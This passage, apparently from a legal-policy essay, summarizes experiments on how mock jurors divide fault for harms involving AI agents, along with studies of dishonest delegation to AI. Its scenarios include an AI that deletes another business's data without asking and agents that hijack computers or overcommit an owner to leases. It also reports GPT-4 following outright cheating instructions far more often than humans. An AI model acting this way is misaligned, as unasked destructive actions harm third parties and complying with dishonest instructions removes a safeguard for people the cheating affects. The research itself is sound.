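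### When the AI cannot take its share

Rating Brown and the AI separately is easier than a juror's job, because a juror has to divide 100% of the fault and cannot give any of it to software. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what happens to the AI's share. They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree and taught them a simplified legal idea of fault, which requires a lack of care that made a difference to the outcome and a type of harm that people could foresee. Each mock juror then judged two of four accidents, all of which cost the victim $100,000:

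- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan makes recordings of an influencer's voice crying for help, one with an AI system and the rest with ordinary software. A scammer plays one of them to her husband, who pays a ransom.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man gets an AI diet plan from a friend, who adds his own advice to fast. The man ignores the plan's warning about kidney conditions and ends up in hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system. The system learns parts of it and repeats them to strangers, and the publisher cancels the book.
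- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. It finds the server full and deletes old orders without asking, most of which belong to a neighbour's electronics shop.

The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that developed and deployed it. Then they learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.

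About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case, and a quarter of the individual verdicts did so. This is much less blame than the AI received in the bank studies, perhaps because these jurors had learned a legal test and had only 100 points to share. Jurors faulted the AI more often in the leaked-manuscript (40%) and data-loss (37%) cases than in the kidnapping (16%) and weight-loss (10%) cases. The AI made its own decision to delete the files, but it decided nothing in the manuscript case and only repeated what it had learned, so the AI's own decisions don't seem to explain the higher rates. Jurors may have been responding only to the fact that the company's product had plainly contributed to the harm in both cases.

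Jurors' ratings of how well the AI products they used every day could plan or feel were at most weakly related to the fault they assigned, so a belief that machines have minds does not by itself explain why some jurors faulted the AI. This gives little support to Danaher's worry that companies will make robots more humanlike to attract blame, though nobody in the experiment met a humanlike robot.

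In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had faulted the AI (73%), the victim, the user or both took on a meaningful extra share of the blame once the AI was off the list. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it against a benchmark in which the company takes on all of the AI's share. They don't insist that this benchmark is right, and a juror could sensibly raise everyone's share in proportion. By that standard, the victim or user still took on more than their proportional share in 27% of the verdicts. Nobody repeated the exercise with the AI still on the list, so some of the movement may come from people changing their minds.

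Three jurors in the manuscript case began with the same verdict of 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. Their second verdicts would divide the $450,000 loss of the stranger whose computers an agent took over as follows:

| What the juror did with the AI's 15% | Victim bears | Company owes | User owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company (10/55/35) | $45,000 | $247,500 | $157,500 |
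| Raised every share in proportion (12/47/41) | $54,000 | $211,500 | $184,500 |
| Moved it, and more, to the victim and user (25/30/45) | $112,500 | $135,000 | $202,500 |

The victim collects $67,500 less under the third juror's verdict than under the first's, even if both defendants can pay. If the user is insolvent and the company owes only its own share, the victim collects $135,000 instead of $247,500. In Maryland, where any fault by the victim can bar the claim, the victim would collect nothing under any of the three verdicts.

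California's ban on blaming the AI may not prevent this, because it restricts only what defendants argue, and jurors can still blame the AI without being prompted. One juror in the data-loss case gave the AI 65% of the blame and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since the company hadn't been directly involved in the deletion. Telling such a juror that the AI cannot bear fault doesn't explain who should bear its share instead. A judge could add that the AI's actions count as evidence about the people and companies behind it, but nobody has tested whether that would help.

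Nguyen and colleagues instead propose extending joint and several liability, California's rule for economic losses, to all careless deployers and users of generative AI. If the user were insolvent, the victim could then collect $337,500 from the company under the third juror's verdict, compared with $405,000 under the first juror's. The rule would protect the victim when jurors shift fault to a user who can't pay, but the victim would still lose $67,500 because the third juror assigned more of the fault to the victim.

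In the last part of the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues explained various liability rules to the jurors and showed them what each verdict would be worth. Very few changed their verdicts enough to trigger or escape a rule. One did raise the company's share from 10% to 51%, exactly the figure needed to make it liable for everything, and justified this with an assumption about the company's promises that was not in the story. However, the experiment never said which defendants had money. Jurors in a real trial who knew about the rule and could see that the user was a struggling shopkeeper might be more tempted to invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim got paid.

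Real jurors also hear witnesses and lawyers for days and then argue with one another, while the participants read a paragraph and decided alone. Many disputes over an agent's contracts would never reach a jury, and English civil courts rarely use juries. The experiment is good evidence that people don't always initially assign the AI's share of the blame to the company that made it, but it doesn't reliably show how often a real jury's verdict would be wrong.

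### What a vague goal can hide

A person may also choose how to instruct an agent with blame in mind. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. The true total was 35, and someone who reported a six every time would get 60 cents, so lying could earn them an extra quarter of a dollar. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

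| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose which examples the program would learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, such as "if I roll a one, report a six", but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the program. In a second experiment, where delegating was optional, those who delegated behaved in much the same way. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* quotes Zoe Rahwan as saying that AI puts a "convenient moral distance" between people and what they do.

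The 15% figure should be read cautiously because the researchers counted every setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. A later experiment, in which people typed their instructions in ordinary language, is a better comparison for most of today's agents. By their own description, only about a quarter of those people asked for any cheating, and they asked no more of it from a machine than from a human. This suggests that the dial contributed more to the cheating than the use of a machine did. But nobody in these experiments set a dial for a human agent, so the results don't show that people would ask an employee for less cheating if they could give instructions that vaguely.

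Using a machine makes more difference once the instruction has been given. When asked to cheat outright, 42% of human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Newer models may refuse more often. But when an employer hints at something dishonest, the chance that an employee will refuse has always been a safeguard, and it was much weaker with these models.

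Delegating to a machine can also reduce the punishment people receive when things go wrong. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment in which people chose whether their own score on logic puzzles or an agent's would determine a stranger's pay. The agent was either another participant or an algorithm that performed equally well. The stranger could then raise or cut the chooser's pay. After a bad result, strangers treated choosers who had delegated to a machine more leniently than those who had delegated to a person. The choosers do not seem to have expected this, since they delegated to machines about as often as to people.

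In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked 5,639 people to choose between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin supplements for seven. Participants handed the choice over more often when they could give it to an AI than when they could give it to another person. They had no money to gain either way, and the researchers found evidence that some wanted to avoid responsibility for the choice.

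These sums are tiny, and nobody was running a business. Still, the findings are a reason not to treat a vague goal as proof of innocence. People rated Brown's blame at 87 when he ordered the hack and 50 when he asked only for quick money. If he had wanted the hack but deliberately not said so, people who saw only his instruction would presumably have given him the same 50.

Most people who tell an agent to grow a shop want a bigger shop, and the owner in the example had at least named a budget, so it would be equally wrong to treat a vague goal as a disguised order. To tell the two kinds of user apart, a court would need evidence beyond the instruction, such as whether the owner ignored a warning about the leases or had seen the agent overspend before. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that let people easily claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret their instructions.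 The shop's agent, for example, could be designed not to start until the owner has entered the most it may commit her to. She could still enter $600,000, but it would then be hard for her to claim that the leases were the agent's idea alone.
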